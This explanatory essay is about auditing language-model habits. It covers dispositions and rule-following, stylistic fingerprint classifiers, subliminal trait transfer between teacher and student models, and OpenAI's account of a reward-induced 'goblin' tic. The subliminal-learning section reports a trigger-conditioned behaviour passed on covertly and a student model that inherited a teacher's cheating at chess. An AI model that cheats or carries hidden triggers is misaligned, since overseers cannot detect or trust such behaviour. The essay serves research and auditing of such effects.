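# Auditing Behavioural Dispositions and Stylistic Regularities in Language Models

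## What does it mean to say that a model has a habit, a disposition or a rule?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a half-written letter. People who use one often soon notice patterns in its output, such as a favourite phrase, heavy hedging or a readiness to agree with the user. Some of these patterns are harmless matters of style, but others affect safety, because a model that agrees with its users will also agree with them when they are wrong. An audit tests a stated claim about a model's behaviour, with known or estimated error rates, so an auditor who has noticed a pattern has to decide how strong a claim to make. "The model often does this" is a fairly weak claim. "The model will do this for users nobody has tested" is stronger, and "the model does this because it has detected a certain kind of situation" is stronger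 still.

### How a model produces text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then samples, which means it picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the process with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The software might pick "David", add it to the text and feed the longer text back into the model, and the next pick might be "Fincher". An answer of several hundred words takes several hundred such picks, and two runs on the same question can diverge at any of them.

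Temperature is a setting of the lottery. The network gives each token i a raw score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that a model finishing an answer either offers further help, with probability 0.8 at temperature T = 1, or produces a marker that ends the answer, with probability 0.2. The odds of an offer are 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 they become 16 to 1, and the offer appears in about 94% of runs. At T = 2 they are 2 to 1, and it appears in about 67%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely continuation approaches 1, so even a 51 to 49 preference would look like a fixed rule. The network is the same in all of these cases, so a reported rate is incomplete without the temperature.

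The scores come from training. The network first learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of internet text. An algorithm adjusts its parameters, which can number in the hundreds of billions, to make the true next token more probable. Later training, called post-training, uses example answers, human or model preferences, or rewards to turn a program that continues any text into one that answers questions in a recognisable manner.

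Finally, the operator of a service places text called the system prompt before the conversation, and users do not usually see it. It may instruct the model to be brief or to end every answer with an offer of help. The text a user sees therefore depends on the trained network, the sampling settings, the system prompt and the conversation so far. A claim about "the model" is ambiguous until the auditor says which of these it covers.

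### Three claims about one pattern

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers from a model and finds that 600 end with an offer of further help. What can the auditor conclude?

A statistical regularity is a feature that occurs in a model's outputs at a different rate from a stated baseline, whatever the cause. Suppose a model closes 600 of 1,000 answers with an offer. If human experts did so in 50 of 1,000 answers to the same questions, the model shows a large regularity relative to them. If the baseline is instead other chat assistants, and they did so in 580 of 1,000, the gap of 20 is about what chance would produce, so the same 600 offers are no longer evidence of a regularity. A large fresh sample at the baseline rate would be strong evidence against a claimed regularity. Because the definition leaves the cause open, a script that pasted the offer under 600 answers would produce the same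 regularity as a model that wrote it.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under stated conditions, including conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose the 1,000 questions were all in English and all about cooking. The claim "This model tends to close with an offer when it answers a practical question" is then also a prediction about questions on tax and questions in Portuguese. An auditor can support the claim by writing down such predictions and then testing them. If the rate of offers falls to the baseline when the questions are about tax, the claim fails and the auditor has to narrow it to cooking. The claim fails in a different way if the offers stop when the auditor removes the system prompt. The network may still tend to make offers when instructed to, but that is much less surprising.

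A model has a rule when it detects a particular condition and gives a particular response because of it. It is not enough for the model's output to fit the rule. Suppose the proposed rule is "when the answer completes the user's request, offer more help", and offers do follow complete answers and rarely follow incomplete ones. The same pattern would appear if complete answers tended to end in a neat closing paragraph and that paragraph triggered the offer. To separate the two explanations, the auditor needs complete answers that stop abruptly and incomplete answers that close neatly. If the offers follow the neat paragraph whether or not the request has been completed, the model does not have the proposed rule.

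### Chance and stable tendencies

A model that chooses its words at random, according to probabilities, can still have a disposition, just as a bent coin can have a bias. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, that bias is a stable property of the coin, even though nobody can predict the next toss. The more often the coin is tossed, the more precisely we can estimate the bias. Similarly, if a model's true rate of ending an answer with an offer is 60%, a sample of 100 answers will usually contain between 50 and 70 that do so, and in a sample of 1,000 the share will usually be between 57% and 63%.

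The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a proposal by Manley and Wasserman that suits such cases well. On their account, an object is disposed to respond in circumstances C if it would respond in a suitable proportion of C-cases, which are scenarios that specify everything causally relevant to the response. This explains how dispositions can come in degrees, since one glass can break in a larger share of cases than another. However, there are infinitely many possible cases, some presumably deserve more weight than others, and nobody has a standard for comparing the proportions. Auditors face a smaller version of this problem when they choose which prompts to test, because any rate they measure is relative to that set of prompts.

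An average can also hide how a habit varies between questions. Six hundred offers in 1,000 answers might come from a 60% chance on every question, or from certainty on 600 how-to questions and no chance on the other 400. Running each question repeatedly distinguishes the two cases. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning in models trained with rewards, measures capability one question at a time. To exclude lucky guesses, it counts a question as reliably solvable only if the model's probability of solving it reaches a set minimum, and the same method works for habits.

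### Masks, finks and mimics

A thing can have a disposition without displaying it. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing has the disposition to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s. On this analysis, a glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed the analysis, but most philosophers now think it is wrong, or at least needs repair.

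One kind of counterexample is a mask. A fragile glass inside protective packing would not break if struck, yet it seems to be as fragile as ever. Another kind is a fink, which C. B. Martin introduced with the example of a machine attached to a dead electrical wire. The machine detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the conditional is true, although the untouched wire is dead. On a reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) replaces the machine with a sorcerer who would cast a protective spell on a certain fragile glass the instant anyone struck it. The sorcerer has not yet changed the glass, which is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it must be just as fragile as they are, even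 though it would not break if struck.

An object can also mimic a disposition, behaving as if it had one that it lacks. The encyclopedia retells Lewis's story of a man who hates styrofoam so much that he tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish ends up in pieces when struck, but nobody would call it fragile.

Masks, mimics and finks all have counterparts in an audit. A system prompt that forbids closing offers masks a tendency that the network still has. A script that adds offers to the end of answers mimics a tendency that the network may lack. A service would have a finkish tendency if its original model tended to answer thanks with an offer, but the service switched to a different model as soon as the user wrote "thank you". The thanks would then remove the model that would have made the offer. An auditor who sees only the final text can misjudge the tendency in each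 case.

Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis by specifying the conditions more precisely. They hold that the packed glass has no disposition to break when struck, but does have one to break when struck without packing. For an auditor, this suggests stating the conditions in full. If the conditions shrink to "provided nothing interferes", the claim becomes empty, because no result could refute it. Someone who explains away each failed prediction about a model as interference has made this mistake. It helps to list the possible interferences before the test.

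Lewis repairs the analysis by adding a causal basis. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. This handles the sorcerer, whose spell works by removing B. It handles the packing less well, since the packed glass would keep its molecular structure and still not break. According to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021), no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily, and the paper proposes an analysis in terms of causal networks instead. Even while the question is unsettled, an auditor's claim that a model has a disposition is better founded if someone has found the property that causes the response and shown that the response disappears when that property is removed.

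### Fitting a rule and following it

In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher trains a pupil to write number series on command. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes the even numbers and passes every test up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an instruction to start by adding 2 and to increase the step by 2 after every thousand. His answers up to 1000 were correct on either understanding.

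In 1982 Saul Kripke turned this into a general sceptical argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Define "quaddition" as a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both functions. Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant addition all along, and ought to answer 125 rather than 5 to "68 + 57".

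Kripke gives three arguments against the view that a person's dispositions, including those that have never shown themselves, determine which rule the person is following. First, dispositions are also finite, since some numbers are too large for any human brain to add. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, and this view would have to treat a systematic mistake as the right answer to some other sum. Third, a disposition concerns what someone would answer, while a rule concerns what they should answer. Philosophers still dispute how strong these arguments are, but the arguments show why saying that someone has a disposition is different from saying that they follow a rule.

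An auditor's record of 1,000 prompts leaves open how the model would respond to any other prompt. If each of ten untested prompts may or may not draw an offer, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and adding any one of them to the record gives a rule that fits the record perfectly. Most of these rules are silly, but some are plausible. For example, "offer after a complete answer", "offer after a complete answer of under 300 words" and "offer after a complete answer unless the user has said goodbye" all give the same results on a record that contains no answers of 300 words or more and no goodbyes.

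Kripke's sceptic grants every fact about past behaviour and asks what could settle which rule was being followed. An auditor has a smaller problem, because new observations can rule out some of the candidates. It makes sense to choose prompts for which the plausible rules predict different responses. This is worth doing even when one rule looks much simpler than the rest, because training may not have produced the pattern a person would find simplest.

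Boghossian (2012) argues in *Blind Rule-Following* that conforming to a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it. Infinitely many rules fit any stretch of behaviour, and it would be absurd to say that someone follows them all. A person can also follow a rule but fail to conform to it, either by not noticing that its condition holds or by noticing and slipping. For example, a man who answers an email at once follows the rule "answer any email that calls for an answer immediately upon receipt" only if that rule is his reason for replying at once.

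Boghossian allows a weaker sense of rule-following for machines. A calculator follows the rule for addition if it has internalised the rule through programming and the rule explains its answers, and we need not suppose that it acts for reasons. This sense is about right for language models, since it requires a causal explanation but doesn't require us to decide whether the model has a mind. Under it, a model that makes offers after only 85% of complete answers may still follow the rule but sometimes miss the condition, and offers after 100% of them would not establish that it follows the rule.

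### Behaviour and what lies behind it

Dispositionalist philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The relevant dispositions may include tendencies to enter other mental states as well as outward behaviour, but the view requires no particular inner structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on such views, language agents (programs that combine a language model with stored memories and plans) already have beliefs and desires. Representationalists, who may well be the majority in the philosophy of mind, think inner structure matters more than dispositionalists allow.

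The objection to relying on behaviour alone is that the same behaviour can have different sources. Wittgenstein imagines a man who learns a Russian sentence by heart and recites it while looking at the printed words. He may sound just like someone who is reading, and a new sentence would expose him only if somebody thought to test him with one. Keeling and Street raise a related doubt about measuring confidence. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 independent trials, researchers may infer that it is about 95% confident of the answer. Keeling and Street think it is a distinct possibility that models have degrees of confidence but that such methods fail to measure them. Evidence that a model's answers and choices are coherent helps somewhat, but it is also behavioural. An auditor can avoid much of this dispute, because the claim that a model tends to close with an offer does not imply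 that it wants to help.

### Four tests

Repetition is the easiest test. The auditor asks the same question many times, in fresh conversations and at the same settings, and counts how often the behaviour appears. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) cautions against trusting a single case because one failed item may reflect an accident of generation, an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer, which makes it "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Repetition gives a rate with a margin of error. If there is a baseline to compare it with, that rate can support a claim of statistical regularity on the sampled questions, but no stronger claim.

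Rewording a prompt shows whether the pattern depends on exact wording. If the model makes an offer after "How do I poach an egg?" but never after "What is the way to poach an egg?", the auditor has found a rather narrow pattern. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) includes this test in its definition of a capability, which requires the average score over many queries and prompts to stay well above a baseline and to survive small changes that keep the meaning. The same standard applies to habits, except that the wording may itself be the condition, as when a polite question draws a polite close. In that case, failing the test points to a narrower disposition, which the auditor should describe separately.

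Changing the situation means varying what rewording leaves fixed, such as the topic, language, conversation length and system prompt. This test provides the main evidence for a disposition, because claiming a disposition involves predicting behaviour in untested conditions. The evidence is strongest if the auditor chose the new situations and wrote down the expected rates in advance. Removing the system prompt or bypassing the operator's scripts also tends to reveal masks and mimics. Some situations will always remain untested, so how far to trust the extrapolation is a matter of judgement.

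The remaining test is to intervene on the supposed cause. Observation gives P(offer | complete), the share of complete answers followed by an offer. Intervention gives P(offer | do(complete)), where "do" means that the auditor has made the answer complete instead of waiting for a complete one. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses this notation for models that handle images as well as text. It compares success on a task when the prerequisites are left alone, when correct ones are supplied, and when false ones are supplied.

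The same design can test the closing offer. Suppose offers follow 90% of complete answers and 20% of incomplete ones in unedited transcripts. The auditor takes complete answers, cuts the neat closing paragraph without removing anything the user asked for, and lets the model continue from there. If the rate stays near 90%, the rule about completeness has passed a serious test. If it drops to 20%, the paragraph was probably responsible. The reverse edit keeps the paragraph and deletes a step the user needed. The rate should then drop to about 20% if completeness matters and stay near 90% if the paragraph does. Researchers can also alter the network's internal activity, which comes closer to what Lewis meant by a causal basis. Both kinds of intervention test only the causes that researchers thought to vary, and an edited answer may be so unlike the training data that the model's continuation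 is poor evidence about ordinary answers.

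## Can a model be recognised by its writing style?

A classifier, here a program trained to sort texts by source, can often identify a model from a single answer. The output features it uses make up the model's fingerprint. These features are statistical regularities measured against the writing of other models instead of human writing. Researchers have found fingerprints in nearly every group of models they have compared, including models that differ only in the order in which they saw their training data. It is less clear what an auditor can learn about a model from its fingerprint.

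### The attribution experiment

Researchers send the same prompts to several models and label each answer with its source. They train a classifier on most of the answers and test it on the rest. If all the models drew their answers from the same distribution, no classifier could beat chance on the unseen answers, so accuracy reliably above chance means the distributions differ. The prompts have to match, because otherwise a classifier could succeed by learning that one model had received more questions about cooking.

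Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, adapted a language model to identify whether an answer came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier identified the right source for 97.1% of the test answers, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.3% on four smaller open models and 87.3% on the versions of those four without post-training, against 25% for guessing. This suggests that post-training makes models easier to tell apart, but the comparison isn't clean because the versions without post-training were continuing web pages instead of answering users.

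The classifier also worked on unfamiliar prompts. Sun and colleagues trained it on answers to one of four prompt collections and tested it on answers to the other three, repeating this for each collection. Accuracy never fell below 88.3%. Changing the sampling settings had a much smaller effect than changing the model. When the task was to identify which of five temperatures between 0 and 1 a model had used for an answer, accuracy was only 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing.

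### Which features carry the fingerprint

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the text | Accuracy (chance: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
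| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Formatting only, with all words replaced | 73.1% |

A new classifier was trained for each alteration, so these figures measure how much identifying information remains in the altered text, not whether a classifier trained on ordinary text would still work on a paraphrase.

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument but keeps the vocabulary, and it lowers accuracy by only about six points. Much of what identifies a model must therefore be how often it uses particular words. A far simpler classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs still reached 85.5% accuracy. Its most useful features included "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. The experiment does not show what in training leads each model to favour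 those phrases.

The paraphrase results are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take the high accuracy to show that meaning carries part of the fingerprint. That is plausible, but a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points, the number of examples and much of the wording. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) altered the text more heavily, using answers from models in eight families. They had a model paraphrase each answer in full, then cut words from both ends and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 55.9%, against 12.5% for guessing, so a good part of the fingerprint remained even though much of it had depended on surface features.

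They also found that accuracy depended heavily on the task. A classifier trained on other prompt collections was 95.3% accurate on requests for argument or advice and 87.8% on creative writing, but only 35.9% on rewriting a text and 39.4% on combining several sources. A model's style is less apparent when the prompt fixes most of the content.

### Closely related models

Models from one family are a harder test than Claude and Gemini, which different companies trained on different data. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to 59.8% on four sizes of Qwen 2.5, where guessing gives 25%. Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models and got accuracies between 61% and 72%, where guessing gives 50%. The hardest pair to tell apart was the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

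The classifier could still tell distilled models from their teachers, even though distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. It separated a Llama student from its teacher 74.6% of the time, a Gemma student 77.9% of the time, and a Mistral student 99.6% of the time.

The most closely related models in the study were made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original network and trains a small addition to it. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems, then scaled the addition from zero to full strength in seven steps. The further a version was from the original, the more easily the classifier told the two apart. But at most steps, the classifier performed close to chance when distinguishing neighbouring versions of the Llama model. A series of changes can therefore produce a recognisably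 different model even when each change is nearly undetectable in single answers.

All of these experiments gave the models something to write about, but Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, did not set a topic. They gave sixteen open models fragments such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, without the usual markers that divide a conversation into turns, and collected 256,000 texts. The models wrote about very different things. Programming and mathematics made up over half of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, while Llama wrote more literature and psychology. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. A classifier using a numerical summary of each text identified the model's family 80.4% of the time. It identified the individual model only 49.6% of the time, but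 this is still well above the 6% or so expected from guessing among sixteen models.

### Why thousands of texts can settle what one cannot

The highest accuracy anyone can achieve on a single text depends on how much the two distributions overlap, and it can be calculated with an exact formula. An accuracy of 61% on one answer may therefore be a stronger result than it sounds.

Suppose a text x comes from model P or model Q with equal probability. P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that each model would produce x. The best possible guess is always the model more likely to have produced the text, which gives

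best accuracy = Σ_x ½ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)| is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the models never produce the same text.

Suppose the only difference between two models, P and Q, is that a certain phrase appears in 2% of P's texts and 1% of Q's. The total variation distance between them is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, so the best possible accuracy from one text is 50.5%. The best strategy is to answer P when the phrase is present and Q when it is absent. This is right for 2% of P's texts and 99% of Q's, an average of 50.5%.

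It is easier to tell P from Q with 1,000 texts that are known to come from the same model. P would produce the phrase in about 20 of them and Q in about 10. These counts vary by chance, but attributing the texts to P if at least 15 contain the phrase, and to Q otherwise, gives the right answer about 91% of the time. With 5,000 texts, the expected counts are 100 and 50, and the accuracy is above 99%. These figures assume that the texts are independent. Five thousand answers to the same fifty questions would provide less evidence.

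The same arithmetic helps to explain why one long answer is often enough to identify a model. An answer of several hundred words can reveal many small preferences, and a classifier can add them up. Modarres and colleagues found that, for their most heavily altered texts, accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the start or middle of an answer and about 50% with the full answer.

A classifier's measured accuracy can also be used in the formula to get a lower bound on the distance. No classifier can beat the best possible accuracy in the long run, so an accuracy of a implies a distance of at least 2a − 1, give or take sampling error. The 99.3% that Sun and colleagues report for GPT-4o against Claude implies a distance of at least 0.986, and the 61.4% for the two sizes of Llama 3.1 implies at least 0.23. However, a low accuracy does not give an upper bound on the distance, because the classifier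 may be bad.

Distance in this sense also has little to do with how much the difference between two models matters. If one model always put two spaces after a full stop and another always put one, the distance between them would be essentially 1, even if they agreed on every question.

### How fingerprints arise

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) first tested six public models of about the same size that had not been post-trained. A classifier identified which model had written a text 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. The obvious explanation is that the models had different training data. The researchers then trained models from scratch to remove the differences between them one at a time.

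They then trained three models of different sizes on the same 100 billion tokens. Accuracy fell to 55.6%, against 33.3% for guessing. Next, they kept the size the same and varied only the random seed, which sets both the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. The three models could still be told apart with 46.1% accuracy, although they scored about the same on standard tests of reasoning. When only the starting weights differed, accuracy was 39.9%. When they fine-tuned one model three times on the same examples in different orders, accuracy was 40.3%.

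These accuracies are low, and the differences shrank as training continued, up to a trillion tokens. The differences were mostly in word frequencies, and Suzuki and colleagues think they are unlikely to cause practical problems. Still, the result should worry anyone who wants to infer a model's character from its stylistic fingerprint, because random shuffling was enough to make the models distinguishable, and nobody chose the seed to make a model more cautious or agreeable.

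A model can also pick up another model's style through fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. An auditor who recognises a style may therefore be recognising the model that wrote the training data.

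### Preferences passed on through numbers

In that experiment, a reader could have seen the style in the training data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger effect, subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the cat prompt. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student then names the cat far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

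The main condition for a trait to pass from teacher to student is that both start from the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original study, notes that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The condition may not be absolute, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

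In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed explanation of why a shared start matters. They found that the prompt about the animal acts on the teacher roughly like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the network's internal activity. That vector makes the teacher favour the animal and also slightly shifts the numbers it produces. A student with the same network can best imitate those numbers by acquiring a similar vector, which brings the preference with it. The same vector would not have the same effect in a different network.

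Two results support this account. When Blank and colleagues restored the student's activity along the learned direction to its original value, over half of the acquired preference disappeared. Steering also predicted which preferences would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect on the model's stated preference, and the students did not pick up those preferences. The signal in the numbers seems to be sparse. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced it to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and hiding those positions from the student mostly removed the transfer.

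Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about how much the effect matters. In their experiments it depended on the size of the LoRA addition, and it vanished when they trained the whole network. It also depended on context. One student was trained, with Qwen's standard system prompt, on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt and in 12.9% when tested with an empty system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor who tested this student only without the prompt would have found almost no effect. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with low-rank training, so the limitation seems well supported for small open models. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent transfer in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is less clear whether the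 limitation applies there.

Traits other than animal preferences can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on no prompts with a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could not otherwise win. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the numbers alone. It still showed the behaviour much less often than the teacher.

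It is not always clear what the student has learned from its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student whose teacher favoured one colour could shift more towards a different colour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that if the teacher loves owls, a student that names owls may have learned the preference or only the concept.

### What a classifier proves

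A classifier that beats chance on unseen texts shows that the models' outputs are distributed differently on prompts of the kind tested. The evidence for this statistical regularity is about as good as evidence about language models gets, but it does not identify a disposition. Even if a classifier could perfectly separate numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher model from those generated by an ordinary model, its accuracy would not reveal that the difference involved cats. Researchers found the preference in the student model, which was trained on the teacher's numbers, by asking it about animals.

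A fingerprint also depends on which models are being compared, whereas a disposition is a property of a single model. "Certainly" helps to separate GPT-4o from Claude, but it would not separate GPT-4o from a third model that used the word equally often. A classifier of this kind also has to assign every answer to one of the models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training set and tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's.

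A stylistic feature that survives paraphrase, translation and a new set of prompts may be more than a surface accident. The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained kept working on prompt collections that were not used to train it, so at least some of the tendencies behind the fingerprint hold beyond the prompts used to find them. But an auditor cannot tell from the classifier's accuracy what those tendencies are. To claim a disposition, the auditor would still have to name one, state the conditions under which it should appear, and test that prediction on the model. A claim that the model follows a rule would also need evidence of what triggers the response.

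## Where do stylistic habits come from?

The order of the training data alone can make two models distinguishable, but the habits that users complain about are much larger than these differences. Researchers usually suspect that post-training causes these habits. The word "delve" was an early case. Juzek and Ward (2025) asked why ChatGPT used it so often, and Boggia (2026) reports in *Artificial Epanorthosis* that they found no evidence that the network's architecture, the way the software picks tokens or the raw training data was responsible. Their comparisons of models were consistent with training on human preferences playing a part, but they left the question open. Such words also spread into published science. Kobak and colleagues studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. Outside researchers cannot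 inspect the rewards a company used in training, so they have to rely on evidence such as word counts.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company, which could inspect its own rewards, traced a verbal habit to one of them. It includes percentages and charts but no underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the account.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This is a statistical regularity relative to the earlier traffic, but it does not show that the new model caused the increase, since users may also have changed what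 they asked about. The percentages also do not show how common the words were, and OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time.

A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". This time OpenAI found that the word clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several available personalities, whose system prompt asked for a playful and nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

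That is still a correlation. People who pick a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the prompt itself encourages whimsy. Comparing versions of the model helps answer both objections. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* reproduces an OpenAI chart of the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881.4% under Nerdy, 737.3% under Quirky and 452.9% under Cynical, and barely changed under Professional and Efficient. Nerdy's users and their interests presumably did not change enough in a few months to explain a roughly fortyfold increase, so the model probably changed.

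OpenAI next looked at training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but it must be at least 21 to yield this percentage. Even with 21, chance would produce such a lopsided result only about 1% of the time if the datasets were independent.

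Holding the task fixed rules out the topic as an explanation, but an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. A sharper test would replace "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in a single answer and score both versions. The distinction matters more for the remedy than for explaining the rise. If goblins accompany the playfulness that is rewarded, training will still produce more goblins, but a reward for playfulness in general could easily produce some other tic. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist interviewed by Northeastern Global News, thinks the model learned a narrow way to satisfy a broad idea of nerdiness. His reading of OpenAI's findings is plausible, but it isn't independent evidence for them.

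The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training in both conditions, found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion, and concluded that the habit had transferred from one condition to the other. Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would any other influence that acted on both conditions, such as a second reward that gave higher scores to colourful metaphors. OpenAI does not report the direct test, which would be to train the model again without the Nerdy reward and count mentions of goblins in ordinary answers.

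Researchers can build a small controlled version of the case. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned behaviour carries over between contexts, used a small Qwen model to answer 10,000 prompts, with a system prompt requiring a nerdy persona and a mention of a goblin. The researchers kept only the answers that mentioned one. With data like these, researchers know the source of the habit from the start, so they can measure how far it spreads.

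OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and the tic becomes more common in the model's output. Some of that output then serves as example answers in later training, which makes the tic more common still. A search of the example answers used for GPT-5.5 found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the example answers contained tic words, but not how much the loop contributed to the tic.

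In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and the rate of creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This was close to an intervention on the prompt, but it did not test the role of the reward. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4. By then the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had accompanied the reward, so an auditor who had described it as a disposition to mention goblins when asked to be nerdy would have defined its conditions too narrowly.

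For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the data. If the resulting models use these words less often, that will be the best evidence that the explanation is right, although it won't show which of the two changes mattered. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI instead added an instruction, quoted by Mother Jones, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction only masks the habit, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

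### How often, and when

The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly tied to what the passage needs, and notes that raw frequency is not enough to identify one. Mentioning a goblin, for example, is appropriate in an answer about folklore.

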